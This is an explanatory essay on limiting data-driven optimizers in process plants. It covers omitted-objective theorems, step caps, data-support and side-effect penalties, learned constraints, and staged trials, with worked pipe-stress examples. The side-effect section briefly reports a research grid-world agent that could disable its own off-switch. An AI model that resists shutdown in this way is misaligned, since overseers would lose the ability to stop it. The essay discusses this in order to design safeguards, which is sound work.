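Experiments disrupt production, and Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, accepts that ordinary data are sometimes plentiful and good enough for a decision, while criticizing the rush to rely on data alone. *RSM Simplified*, an introduction to designed experiments, is therefore too strict when it urges readers to vow never to replace an experiment with a regression or neural network fitted to historical records.

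Sadati, Chinnam and Zafar Nezhad (2017), in *Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes*, argue that routine records can replace costly experiments if they cover the process adequately, particularly where it has run under varied conditions. They developed their method after a large tyre maker asked for help making its rubber's viscosity more consistent. They also cite a vaccine manufacturer that tracked the nine variables that best explained the variation in its yield, then raised the yield by 50%, worth $5 million to $10 million a year. A gain that follows a real change is better evidence than any analysis of old records, although companies rarely publicize failed attempts.

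Varied conditions provide overlap, but they don't rule out confounding. Sadati and colleagues count manual interventions among the useful sources of variety, and Box's operators varied the pressure by hand in half their batches. The risk of confounding depends on whether the records include the reasons for each change. When a rule-based controller acts only on recorded readings, the basis for every change is on record, but there may be too little variation to learn from. Human operators produce more variation, often for reasons that only they know. The best routine records contain changes made for recorded reasons or for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a price or a delivery date.

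Under those conditions, even data from a plant under automatic control can be excellent. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) reports that such data sometimes give better results than data collected with the controller off, partly because feedback keeps the plant in a range where it responds more simply. According to the same overview, the outside changes must be varied enough to reveal how the plant behaves. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) explains that whether data collected under automatic control can determine a model's parameters depends on prior knowledge of the process and its controller, as well as on which inputs varied.

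Another defence of routine data rests on latent-variable methods, which condense hundreds of readings into a few combinations that capture how the readings usually move together. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes their use in monitoring. Engineers fit the combinations to a period of good operation, and software flags new readings that don't fit the pattern. Monitoring of this kind requires no knowledge of cause and effect, because the software only compares the plant with its own past.

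The methods can also support limited changes. Suppose operators of a furnace have always raised fuel and air together. A latent-variable model combines the two into something like a firing rate, and can predict what happens when both rise by 10% as before, but not what happens if fuel rises alone, which might leave fuel unburnt. An optimizer can avoid relying on such unsupported predictions by moving settings only in their familiar combinations. However, this restriction wouldn't have prevented the recommender's error at Box's reactor. High pressure, froth and low yield also form a familiar combination there, but impurity causes it, so operators can't move the whole combination by changing the pressure.

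| Use of the model | What the records need |
|---|---|
| Forecasting while operators carry on as before | Data that represent present habits |
| Detecting abnormal operation | A period that people know was good |
| Moving settings in familiar combinations | Reasons for past changes that are recorded or unrelated to the outcome |
| Moving one setting alone | The same, plus past changes in that setting while the others stayed put |
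| Moving a setting beyond its past range | Reliable physics or a new test |

A recommender changes the data it will learn from later. Bitmead points out that engineers collect data under one way of operating and use them to design another, so they have to judge success in conditions that the old data may not describe. Once operators follow the software's advice, most set-point changes have recorded reasons, which reduces confounding. Rejected recommendations are the exception. If an operator rejects low pressure because of froth and the software stores only the rejection, the next model's data will be confounded in the way Box described. The software should therefore record the operator's reason and what the operator saw at the time.

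## Restricting how far a recommendation may go

A list of limits can be incomplete and a tested model can still be wrong, so engineers also restrict how far the optimizer may move the plant from its current operation. They can cap the size of each change, penalize settings that the plant records barely cover, penalize side effects (effects the objective does not include), or have a program learn limits from past behaviour. These methods are meant to protect quantities that nobody has listed. A theorem from AI research helps explain why such quantities are at risk.

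### A theorem about omitted objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes that people value, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The true value $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are scarce, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing. Each attribute has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The optimizer maximizes a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and is continuous and strictly increasing in the rest.

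If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could give up a little more of that attribute and gain a little more of one that counts. This need not be a disaster, since the gain may be worth the loss. The main theorem states when it becomes one. It concerns the sets

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge w\}.$$

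Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that these sets are compact (closed and bounded) for every level $w$, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes a state either impossible or worse than $w$. The second is that for every $w$, every such proxy and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that, if $b_k$ is below $B$, pushing the proxy to its highest attainable value brings $U$ down to $w$ or lower in the limit.

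A plant only partly meets these assumptions. Trade-offs are common. In the earlier example with a hidden pipe-stress limit, swapping $b$ for $a$ earns more but also puts more stress on the pipe. However, repairing a leaking steam valve saves money and may also reduce wear. Extra margin is worth a lot near a limit and almost nothing far from it, so value does not keep rising strictly as margin grows. The optimizer does reach the maximum of its proxy, but the bounds on the settings also limit the damage, and in the example they keep the stress from exceeding 20.

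*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) shows how much such a floor matters. Suppose two attributes $x$ and $y$ are worth $x + y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimizer that counts only $x$ ends near (4.25, 0). The total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Neth also points out that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Destroying a plant does great but finite harm, so the strict form of the theorem does not cover it.

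Neth's replacement condition, called Actual Balance, fits a plant better. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. In the pipe example, the attribute is the hidden margin. It reaches its minimum at (10, 0), where the plant earns 100 instead of today's 70. The condition therefore holds if a stress of 20 costs the plant more than 30, which a burst pipe surely would. Neither result shows how soon the harm arrives.

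Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that certain remedies work in their model. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Holding the stress at 13 would move the example plant to (3, 7), which earns 72, a safe improvement of 2. Another is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals while the optimizer moves slowly in between. This works if the optimizer never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return, and if each new proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of scarce resource. If the optimizer might waste omitted attributes, the best gain people can guarantee is zero, by switching it off at once.

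Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure the same things that the proxy left out because they weren't measured. Nobody can hold the stress at 13 without a gauge or a formula. Neth more modestly suggests that people stop optimizing when things get worse, but a thinning pipe works normally until it bursts. Practical restrictions therefore limit changes in the quantities engineers can measure, in the hope that the hidden ones won't change either.

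### Capping the size of a change

The simplest restriction lets each setting move no more than a distance $d$ from a reference point $\bar u$:

$$|u_i - \bar u_i| \le d \quad \text{for every setting } i.$$

This restriction needs no sensor or model. Suppose the reference is the operators' usual point, (4, 5). Both settings raise earnings, so the optimizer raises both by $d$ as long as the measured limit on $a + b$ allows it. The stress then rises from 13 to $13 + 3d$, which exceeds its limit of 14 if $d$ is above 1/3.

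More generally, if a unit of change in setting $i$ can raise the hidden quantity by at most $L_i$, the cap is safe when

$$d \sum_i L_i \le H - h(x, z, \bar u),$$

where the right side is the hidden margin. The sum grows with the number of settings, and DeepThermal, the coal-plant recommender, adjusts 30 to 50 of them. If each of 40 settings could raise a hidden temperature by 1 degree per unit, and the margin were 1 degree, no setting could safely move by more than 1/40 of a unit. It is better to cap the total movement, $\sum_i |u_i - \bar u_i| \le D$, because the worst the optimizer can then do is spend the whole allowance on the most harmful setting. In the pipe example that setting is $a$, so the plant is safe if $2D \le 1$.

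Engineers who knew the $L_i$ and the margin could write down the limit directly, so in practice they choose the size of a cap by judgement. Even a well-chosen cap fails if the reference point moves. Suppose $d$ is 1/3, the operators accept the first step, and nothing breaks. The software then uses the new point as its next reference.

| Accepted steps | $a$ | $b$ | Earnings | Stress (limit 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
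| 0 | 4 | 5 | 70 | 13 |
| 1 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 75.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 78.7 | 14.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| 18 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The second step satisfies the cap but breaks the safety limit. Each later step also satisfies the cap, and after 18 of them the plant is where an unrestricted optimizer would have sent it on the first day. Small changes can add up this way without software. At the Richmond refinery, the gas oil left the column 55°F hotter in 2002 than in 1992, an average rise of less than half a degree a month. Almost any cap on monthly changes would have allowed that.

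The remedy is to keep the reference fixed until someone has inspected the equipment and found it sound. If the cap of 1/3 is always measured from (4, 5), the example plant earns 75.3, close to the safe maximum of 76. But a summer reference may work poorly in winter, and a new feedstock may require settings well outside the cap, so a plant may need a separate reference for each way it normally runs. Like any fixed bound, the cap may also become unsafe as the plant ages.

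Some optimizers subtract a penalty for large moves instead of forbidding them. One is HOFLON, which Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, designed for start-ups and changes of product grade. These are jobs that plants have long left to a few expert operators, many of whom are now retiring. The penalty is

$$\lambda_2 \, \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|^2,$$

where $u_k$ is the list of settings at step $k$ and $\lambda_2$ is a weight. Because it measures distance from the last action, it allows the same ratcheting. It can also be very weak. In their follow-up, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, used a weight at which moving the coolant by a twentieth of its range, or 6 degrees, costs about 0.00001 points. The predicted scores of different actions can differ by hundreds of points. Such a penalty can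 settle a choice between nearly equal actions and spare the valves some movement, but it does not hold the optimizer back from anything that looks profitable.

### Staying where the records are thick

A model trained on plant records can badly overestimate or underestimate the value of settings that operators rarely used. The optimizer picks the setting with the highest prediction, so it tends to pick one that the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 untried settings are equally good, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overestimate its top-ranked setting by about 3.2 points.

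HOFLON therefore subtracts a second penalty, for leaving the data support. Its full score for a proposed action is

$$\hat Q(x,u) - \lambda_1 \phi(x,u) - \lambda_2 \|u - u_{k-1}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the predicted long-run return and $\phi$ comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each combination of readings and settings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the combination from them. The rebuilding error is larger for unfamiliar combinations, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON in simulations of a reactor start-up and a grade change on a paper machine. In both, its average score beat the best run in the stored data.

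Chan and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation generally grows away from the data. Apart from the small move penalty, the program maximizes

$$\mu(x,u) - \kappa\,\sigma(x,u),$$

so a higher $\kappa$ makes it more cautious. They tested it on the simulated reactor, which has to reach a set concentration of polymer while staying at 350 kelvin. The stored data held 100 start-ups under conventional controllers, and in every one the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 kelvin.

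| Version | Failed runs | Highest temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| HOFLON without the autoencoder | 4 of 15 | 375 |
| HOFLON with it | 0 of 15 | 364 |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 0$ | 13 of 15 | 568 |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 356 |

With $\kappa = 0$, the failed runs set the coolant to 400 kelvin, the highest value allowed, and the reactor overheated out of control. The model had no data there and returned its default prediction. With $\kappa = 3$, the median run scored higher than the best of the 100 stored start-ups, which shows that this type of caution still allows improvement over them.

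Accuracy on past data did not show which models were dangerous. Chan and colleagues compared two versions of the Gaussian process that predicted held-back runs about equally well. At $\kappa = 1$, one kept the coolant temperature almost constant, while the other typically changed it by more than 4 degrees every half hour. The size of the penalty also matters. At one moment in a start-up, HOFLON's autoencoder penalty varied by only 0.024 points across the possible actions, while the predicted return varied by 247. The penalty prevented failures mainly by deciding between actions with almost equal predicted returns, which is weak protection. A team using such a penalty should compare its size with the gains it has to outweigh.

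These results come from one simulator with a fixed starting state, and the runs differed only in the trained model and the measurement noise. The team did not test changes in the plant or unexpected disturbances. It also chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same noise sequences as in the reported results.

#### Why models can agree and all be wrong

The cooling-plant system measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same records. Such disagreement does not show that a column is missing, because the column is missing for every model. The expected squared error of one model splits into two parts:

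$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{variance between models} + (\text{shared error})^2.$$

Disagreement among models shows only the variance in their predictions. At Box's reactor, where an unrecorded impurity lowered the yield, the 500 low-pressure batches averaged 79. Ten models fitted to resampled versions of those records would differ by only about 0.3 points. All would predict an average yield of about 79 if every batch ran at low pressure, but the true figure is 75. Subtracting three standard deviations from the prediction still leaves 78, so the program would recommend low pressure.

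A data-support penalty can block this recommendation only if the records include froth. Low pressure has never occurred in a frothing batch, so the penalty should then be large. If froth is not recorded, low pressure looks ordinary, because half of all batches ran that way. Before relying on such a penalty, a team should therefore check that the records include whatever operators respond to.

The restriction also has to check combinations of settings rather than each setting alone. Suppose past operators kept $a$ between 3.5 and 4.5 and $b$ between 4.5 and 5.5, but always lowered one when they raised the other. The point (4.5, 5.5) is inside both ranges, but the plant has never run there, and the stress would be 14.5. Checking each range separately would allow this point, but a penalty on unfamiliar combinations could discourage it.

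Data support can also expand by itself if the software retrains on the results of its own recommendations. Settings that were once unusual then count as normal, and the plant moves step by step away from its original settings, just as it does with a moving cap. Engineers can prevent this by measuring familiarity against a fixed set of records that ends at the last inspection, while still training the prediction model on newer data. But even the most familiar setting can become unsafe once corrosion has weakened the equipment.

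### Penalizing side effects

Research on side effects tries to discourage needless damage without a list of everything that could go wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define damage as a loss of options. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the program could get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if $y$ is out of reach. The penalty for being in state $s_t$ instead of a baseline state $s'_t$ is

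$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. Suppose a plant has 100 possible states, all within reach, and time does not matter. If overheating a catalyst puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. The program subtracts a multiple of this from its reward.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with a set of $N$ extra goals. For each goal, $Q_i(s,u)$ is the best score the program could still achieve after taking action $u$ in state $s$. The program then maximizes

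$$r(s,u) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,u) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the program has no reason to resist being switched off.

#### What the experiments found

Both teams used small grid worlds, in which a simulated agent moves between squares. In one of Krakovna's tests, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner is permanent, while pushing it sideways leaves the agent more options. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave both pushes the maximum penalty and did not prevent the push into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes that push more because it makes more states unreachable.

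Other tests varied the baseline, the state with which the world is compared. When Krakovna's team used the starting state, the agent removed a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, provided the program also forecast delayed consequences.

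Turner's team drew the extra goals at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. This is encouraging because nobody had to specify the damage. But the basic version failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. The shutdown would have come slightly later, so looking one step ahead gave a penalty of 1 instead of the 250 warranted by the full consequences. Turner and colleagues suggest forecasting further ahead, and their planning agents looked nine steps ahead. Corrosion at a refinery may take years to matter, and most plant models can't forecast nearly that far.

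#### Damage that no sensor registers

If damage leaves every reading unchanged, the program has the same recorded state before and after it, so any penalty computed from that state is zero, however many extra goals the program considers. The pipe at Richmond carried its full flow while it thinned, and the exchanger at Anacortes worked normally despite hydrogen attack until it burst.

Some hidden damage does reduce what a plant can do. Deposits in a heat exchanger make it harder to reach a high outlet temperature, so an extra goal of reaching that temperature would reflect the loss if the model could predict it. Side-effect penalties can also protect measured quantities that the objective leaves out. At the Chinese data centre, a penalty that included the chillers' spare capacity could have discouraged the system from saving fan power in ways that reduced that capacity.

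Those uses still require the values $Q_i$. Turner's agents learned them over 6,000 practice runs and moved at random in the first 4,000, which no refinery could allow. A plant would need a good simulator to learn them, and the penalty would cover only the effects that the simulator includes.

#### What doing nothing means in a plant

Conditions in a refinery are always changing, because its feed and the weather vary regardless of what the recommender does. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that taking no action can be a poor baseline, and give the example of a car, where following the road is a better baseline.

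Suppose a pipe wears by 1 unit a day, and extra sulfur in tomorrow's crude oil would double that at the present temperature. Operators would normally lower the temperature to bring the wear back to 1, but the recommender proposes leaving the temperature unchanged. Even if the plant could measure the wear, the penalty would depend on the baseline.

| Baseline | Daily wear under it | Extra wear from the proposal | Weakness |
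|---|---|---|---|
| The plant as it was yesterday | 1 | 1 | Penalizes changes that the feed or weather caused |
| Present set points held | 2 | 0 | Ignores harm from failing to respond |
| Operators' usual response | 1 | 1 | Needs a reliable model of what operators do |

The operators' usual response is the best of these for a plant, because normal practice includes the plant's precautions. It is also the hardest to compute, since operators respond to things that the records omit.

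#### Choosing the weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three weaknesses of attainable utility preservation: it has to compute the values for the extra goals, offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. The choice of weight is awkward even when the penalty measures exactly the right thing. Suppose the optimizer in the pipe example pays $\beta$ for each unit of stress above the present 13:

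$$10a + 6b - \beta \max(0,\, 2a + b - 13).$$

Once the plant reaches the measured limit, swapping a unit of $b$ for $a$ earns 4 and adds 1 to the stress. If $\beta$ is below 4, the swap is always worthwhile and the optimizer chooses (10, 0). If $\beta$ is above 4, the swap is never worthwhile above a stress of 13, and the optimizer chooses (3, 7). No weight makes (4, 6), the best safe point, the only optimum. Raising $\beta$ from 3.9 to 4.1 drops the stress from 20 to 13, so a team tuning it by trial and error would get no gradual warning. The weight $\lambda$ had a similar threshold in Turner's tests, where the agent never finished its task if $\lambda$ was above 1.

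### Learning limits from past behaviour

A program may also try to learn the missing rule. This could work for the pipe's limit of $2a + b \le 14$ because the plant records both settings, even though it has no stress gauge. It could not work for a limit that depends on an unrecorded deposit.

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, train a neural network to score every action, with lower scores being better. The score is convex over the actions, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest score. When another program proposes an action, the system nudges it downhill before applying it. In simulated start-ups and grade changes of a polymerization reactor, the combination could outperform conventional control and remained stable. The correction acts at the right moment, just before a setting reaches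 the plant, but the scoring network is also trained offline, so it can't protect a quantity missing from the training data.

#### Labels on whole runs

People can often tell that a run went badly without being able to state the rule it broke. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use such judgments. A person or a monitor labels a whole run acceptable or unacceptable, and a neural network learns which steps were responsible. It gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability that the run is acceptable is

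$$\prod_t p_t.$$

If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, the run has a 49% chance of being acceptable, and the middle step is the likely cause if it isn't. The program computes $-\ln p_t$ for each step, here 0.01, 0.69 and 0.01. To make at least 90% of runs acceptable, it keeps the expected total below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. If the network's predictions are right, this limit is slightly stricter than necessary.

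Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly moving robots. Each had a hidden cost limit of 25, which the program learned only through labels. The method kept its average cost below 25 in all eight tasks of the main comparison, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. A simpler method that also lacked the cost and the limit needed 6,000 or 12,000 labels and exceeded the limit in five of the eight. Caution reduced performance on some tasks. With one simulated robot, the method scored 21% less than a program that knew the true costs. In a small test with human labels, 100 for each training run, a person judged whether a simulated robot fell. The method again broke the rule less often than the other methods.

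The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, which suits corrosion and cracking well. A plant could use inspections to label its runs, counting a period in which a pipe lost too much metal as an unacceptable run. But the number of labels is a serious obstacle, since collecting 3,000 would take 250 years at one inspection a month. The program also needs examples of unacceptable runs, and someone must be able to recognize them. Labels are easier to get for simulated runs, but an expert looking at simulated readings cannot judge damage that the simulator leaves out.

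#### Safe operation as evidence

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that does not need examples of unsafe behavior. It relies on the inference that if an expert has found the most rewarding safe way to do a job, any alternative with a higher reward must break a rule.

The program first learns from the expert's runs how the system responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results and keeps the alternatives that would have earned more. These serve as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour, which nobody has to try. Training also checks that the expert's choices fit the mathematical conditions for an optimum under the learned limit.

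In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden areas overlapped the true ones with an average score of 0.707, where 1 is perfect. The main competing method scored 0.425, although it was also given data from runs that might have broken the rules. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the competing method. Accuracy depended on the quality of the expert. In another test, the program was given the form of the limit and had to estimate only one number, whose true value was −3.0. It estimated −2.98 on one robot, but −2.05 on another, whose recorded run fitted the conditions for an optimum less well.

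If this assumption is true, the operators at (4, 5) are already doing as well as safety permits, so every point that earns more than 70 must be forbidden. That leaves the recommender nothing to propose, even though (4, 6) is safe and earns 76. If the operators could do better, which is the usual reason for buying a recommender, the inference is invalid. The method also treats every old habit as a safety rule, whatever the reason for it. It may be more useful when prices or products change, since the limits that good operators respected last year can still apply after the best settings have changed.

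The opposite error is more dangerous. The method assumes that the expert's runs were safe. It would have learned from Richmond's records that the pipe could run at about 650°F, 100°F above the documented limit.

### Comparing the restrictions

| Restriction | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap from a fixed reference | Large changes, whatever limit they would break | A hidden margin smaller than the cap, or one that shrinks with age | Gains beyond the cap, and a new reference for each way of running |
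| Step cap from the last accepted point | Sudden jumps | Slow drift in a harmful direction | Little, because the optimizer eventually gets its way |
| Data-support penalty | Untried combinations of recorded readings and settings | Unrecorded conditions, and damage at familiar settings | Some real improvements that nobody has tried |
| Side-effect penalty | Loss of measured abilities that the objective ignores | Silent damage, and harm beyond the forecast | A simulator, a sensible baseline and a weight that is hard to tune |
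| Limits learned from labelled runs | Rules that people recognize but can't write down | Damage that the person labelling can't detect | Thousands of labels, some of them on unacceptable runs |
| Limits learned from safe operation | Boundaries that skilled operators respect | Limits the operators did not know about | Improvements the operators had overlooked |

For most plants, the most practical choice is to combine a fixed-reference cap with a data-support penalty. Both take little work to add, and they fail in different circumstances. The penalty can discourage a small change to an untried combination, such as slightly lower pressure in a frothing batch, which a cap would allow. The cap still applies when the models in an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction because a column is missing from the data. Learned limits are better used as suggestions for engineers to investigate, since a proposed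 rule such as $2a + b \le 14$ may lead someone to inspect the pipe.

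## Testing recommendations on the running plant

Even a tightly restricted recommender has learned from records that can mislead about causes, so the team has to test its advice on the plant itself. A careful trial has five stages, each giving the recommender more influence: replay on past data, silent running alongside the operators, advice that operators may refuse, small planned changes, and closed-loop control within narrow bounds. The team should write down in advance which results would stop each stage. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the project will decide whether a bad result counts after they have seen it.

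### Replay and silent running

In a replay, engineers run the recommender on readings from a period excluded from its training and list its proposals. The list shows how often the proposals break a measured limit or fall outside what the data covers. It can't show how the plant would have responded, because the operators usually did something else.

The most useful days to replay are those just before past incidents and near misses. If the recommender would have moved the plant closer to the incident or near miss, the project should stop until someone finds the missing limit. At Box's reactor, where operators raised the pressure to suppress froth, the recommender would propose low pressure for all 500 frothing batches, and any operator who read those recommendations would object.

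The model's predictions for recent months need a separate check. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) lists design changes, fouling and ageing among the reasons why historical data stop representing a plant. If the prediction errors grow towards the present, the model describes an earlier state of the plant.

In silent running, the recommender receives live readings, but only the engineers see its proposals. Live data are often worse than archived data. For example, a laboratory might take a sample at 8:00 and report the result at 14:00, while the archive files it under 8:00. A replay of the archive would then use the result six hours before it was available, making the recommender look better than it is. Silent running also exposes proposals that jump back and forth every few minutes, and proposals made during start-ups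 that the model never learned.

At this stage the engineers can compare each prediction with what happened at the settings the operators chose. Suppose the optimizer keeps the predicted temperature 5 degrees below a limit, but one prediction in twenty is more than 5 degrees too low. The margin is then too small even for familiar settings, and the engineers shouldn't give anyone the recommendations yet.

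### Advice that operators may refuse

Once operators see the advice, their recorded reasons for refusing it can reveal missing limits. If an operator refuses even one recommendation because of a danger not covered by the list of limits, the engineers halt the stage. They then add the limit and repeat the replay, since its absence may affect other proposals.

Comparing accepted advice with refused advice is a poor way to measure the benefit. If operators accept advice mostly in calm hours, the plant will earn more in those hours even when the advice has no effect. This is the same confounding as at Box's reactor. The team can avoid this error by choosing at random, for each shift, whether the software displays its advice. It then compares all the shifts with displayed advice, including those in which the operator refused it, with all the shifts without.

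### Evolutionary operation

Planned changes give much better evidence of cause and effect, because the settings follow a schedule instead of an operator's reactions to the plant. At a time when technical personnel were scarce, Box (1957) proposed in *Evolutionary Operation* that the plant's own staff make such changes during normal production. The changes are small enough that the product stays saleable, and the staff repeat them until the effects stand out from the noise.

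*Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement* (Rutten, 2015) describes the procedure. For two settings, staff run the plant at its usual point and at four points around it, one for each combination of slightly lower and slightly higher values. One pass through the five points is a cycle. After each cycle, staff estimate the effects of the settings and decide whether to run another cycle or move the centre point. The cycles up to a move form a phase.

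The plant in the earlier example earns $10a + 6b$ and has an unmeasured pipe-stress limit of $2a + b \le 14$. Staff vary each setting by 0.25 around the usual point, (4, 5). Each run lasts a day, and other causes make daily earnings vary with a standard deviation of 4.

| $a$ | $b$ | Earnings in the first cycle | Average over 16 cycles | Stress (nobody measures it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 68 | 70.9 | 13 |
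| 3.75 | 4.75 | 71 | 65.8 | 12.25 |
| 4.25 | 4.75 | 73 | 71.6 | 13.25 |
| 3.75 | 5.25 | 64 | 68.4 | 12.75 |
| 4.25 | 5.25 | 75 | 74.6 | 13.75 |

The effect of $a$ is the average at its two high corners minus the average at its two low ones. In the first cycle it is

$$\frac{73+75}{2} - \frac{71+64}{2} = 6.5,$$

and the same calculation for $b$ gives −2.5. The standard error of each effect after $n$ cycles is $4/\sqrt{n}$, so both figures could be noise, and the one for $b$ has the wrong sign. After 16 cycles the standard error is 1. The effects are now 6.0 for $a$ and 2.8 for $b$, close to the true values of 5 and 3. The four corners average 70.1, close enough to the centre's 70.9 that there is no sign of curvature.

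These 16 cycles took 80 days. Changes half as large would be safer, but their effects would also be half as large, so the staff would need four times as many cycles. Rutten notes that supervisors usually want the smallest measurable changes, which can make the number of cycles impractical. Testing more settings also takes more runs. A full set of corners for seven settings needs 128 runs a cycle. A fractional design needs only 8, but it can't separate the effect of one setting from the joint effect of two others, and some dangers arise only from a combination of settings.

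The order of the runs should be random. If staff always ran the high corners on Mondays, they could mistake the effect of Monday's raw material for the effect of the settings. Roesler (2007) also recommends a random order in *EVOPeration*. He uses an invented chemical plant to show why repetition matters. One cycle gives yields of 89, 87, 89, 88 and 90%, with no clear pattern, but after five cycles the staff can see which way to move the settings.

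A result that contradicts the recommender should end the stage. At Box's reactor, the recommender predicts that raising the pressure will lower yield by 8 points. Staff could test this by raising the pressure in randomly chosen non-frothing batches, so that frothing batches keep their protection. With 50 batches at each pressure, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, small enough to distinguish an 8-point loss from no effect.

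But evolutionary operation detects only effects on what someone measures. In the pipe example, the recommender's predictions match the trial, and the obvious next step is to centre a new phase on the best corner, (4.25, 5.25). The highest corner of that phase is (4.5, 5.5), where the stress is 14.5, so the second phase breaks the limit even though every change was small and every result was good. Someone has to inspect the equipment before the centre moves.

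### Programs that choose their own experiments

Some programs choose each trial from the results of earlier ones and come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. A widely used one is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It starts from at least one point that people know is safe. After each trial it receives a noisy reading of a quantity $f$ that must stay at or above a threshold $h$, and it updates a lower bound $\ell(x)$ on that quantity at each point $x$. It then counts a new point $x'$ as safe if

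$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

for some $x$ that it already counts as safe. Here $d$ is the distance between the points, and $L$ is the fastest that $f$ can change with distance. Among the safe points, the program considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region, and tries the one it is most uncertain about.

Suppose the pipe has a stress gauge accurate to within 0.1, $b$ stays at 5, and engineers know that each unit of $a$ adds at most 2.5 to the stress. The quantity to protect is the margin, 14 minus the stress, and the threshold is zero. At $a = 4$ the gauge shows a margin of 1, so the true margin is at least 0.9. The program can safely raise $a$ by 0.9/2.5, or 0.36. (For simplicity, suppose every reading happens to be exact, although the program doesn't know that.)

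| Trial | $a$ | Measured margin | Margin it can rely on | Next safe increase in $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 4.432 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The steps shrink, and $a$ never passes 4.45. The true limit is 4.5.

This calculation can't start without the gauge. Entering earnings as the protected quantity instead would make unsafe trials look safe. In the pipe example, raising $a$ raises earnings, so each trial would move further above the earnings threshold while the stress climbed past 14. Sui and colleagues' original version puts its threshold on the same quantity that it maximizes, which made sense for one of their applications, choosing spinal-cord stimulation for patients.

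*Safe and Adaptive Decision-Making for Optimization of Safety-Critical Systems* (Korkmaz, Zagórowska and Mercangöz, 2022) presents ARTEO, a method that suits plants that can't set aside time for experiments. ARTEO learns during normal operation by giving uncertain settings a bonus in the optimizer's objective, and it checks the safety limits against the pessimistic end of its predictions. Its safety theorem assumes noisy observations of the unknown quantity and a known formula that links it to the limit. *Adaptive Real-Time Exploration and Optimization for Safety-Critical Industrial Systems* (Liu, Korkmaz and Zagorowska) applies ARTEO to a refrigeration system with five compressors, where the safety limit is a maximum total power. A meter can measure total power continuously, but a limit on bearing wear would need a different instrument.

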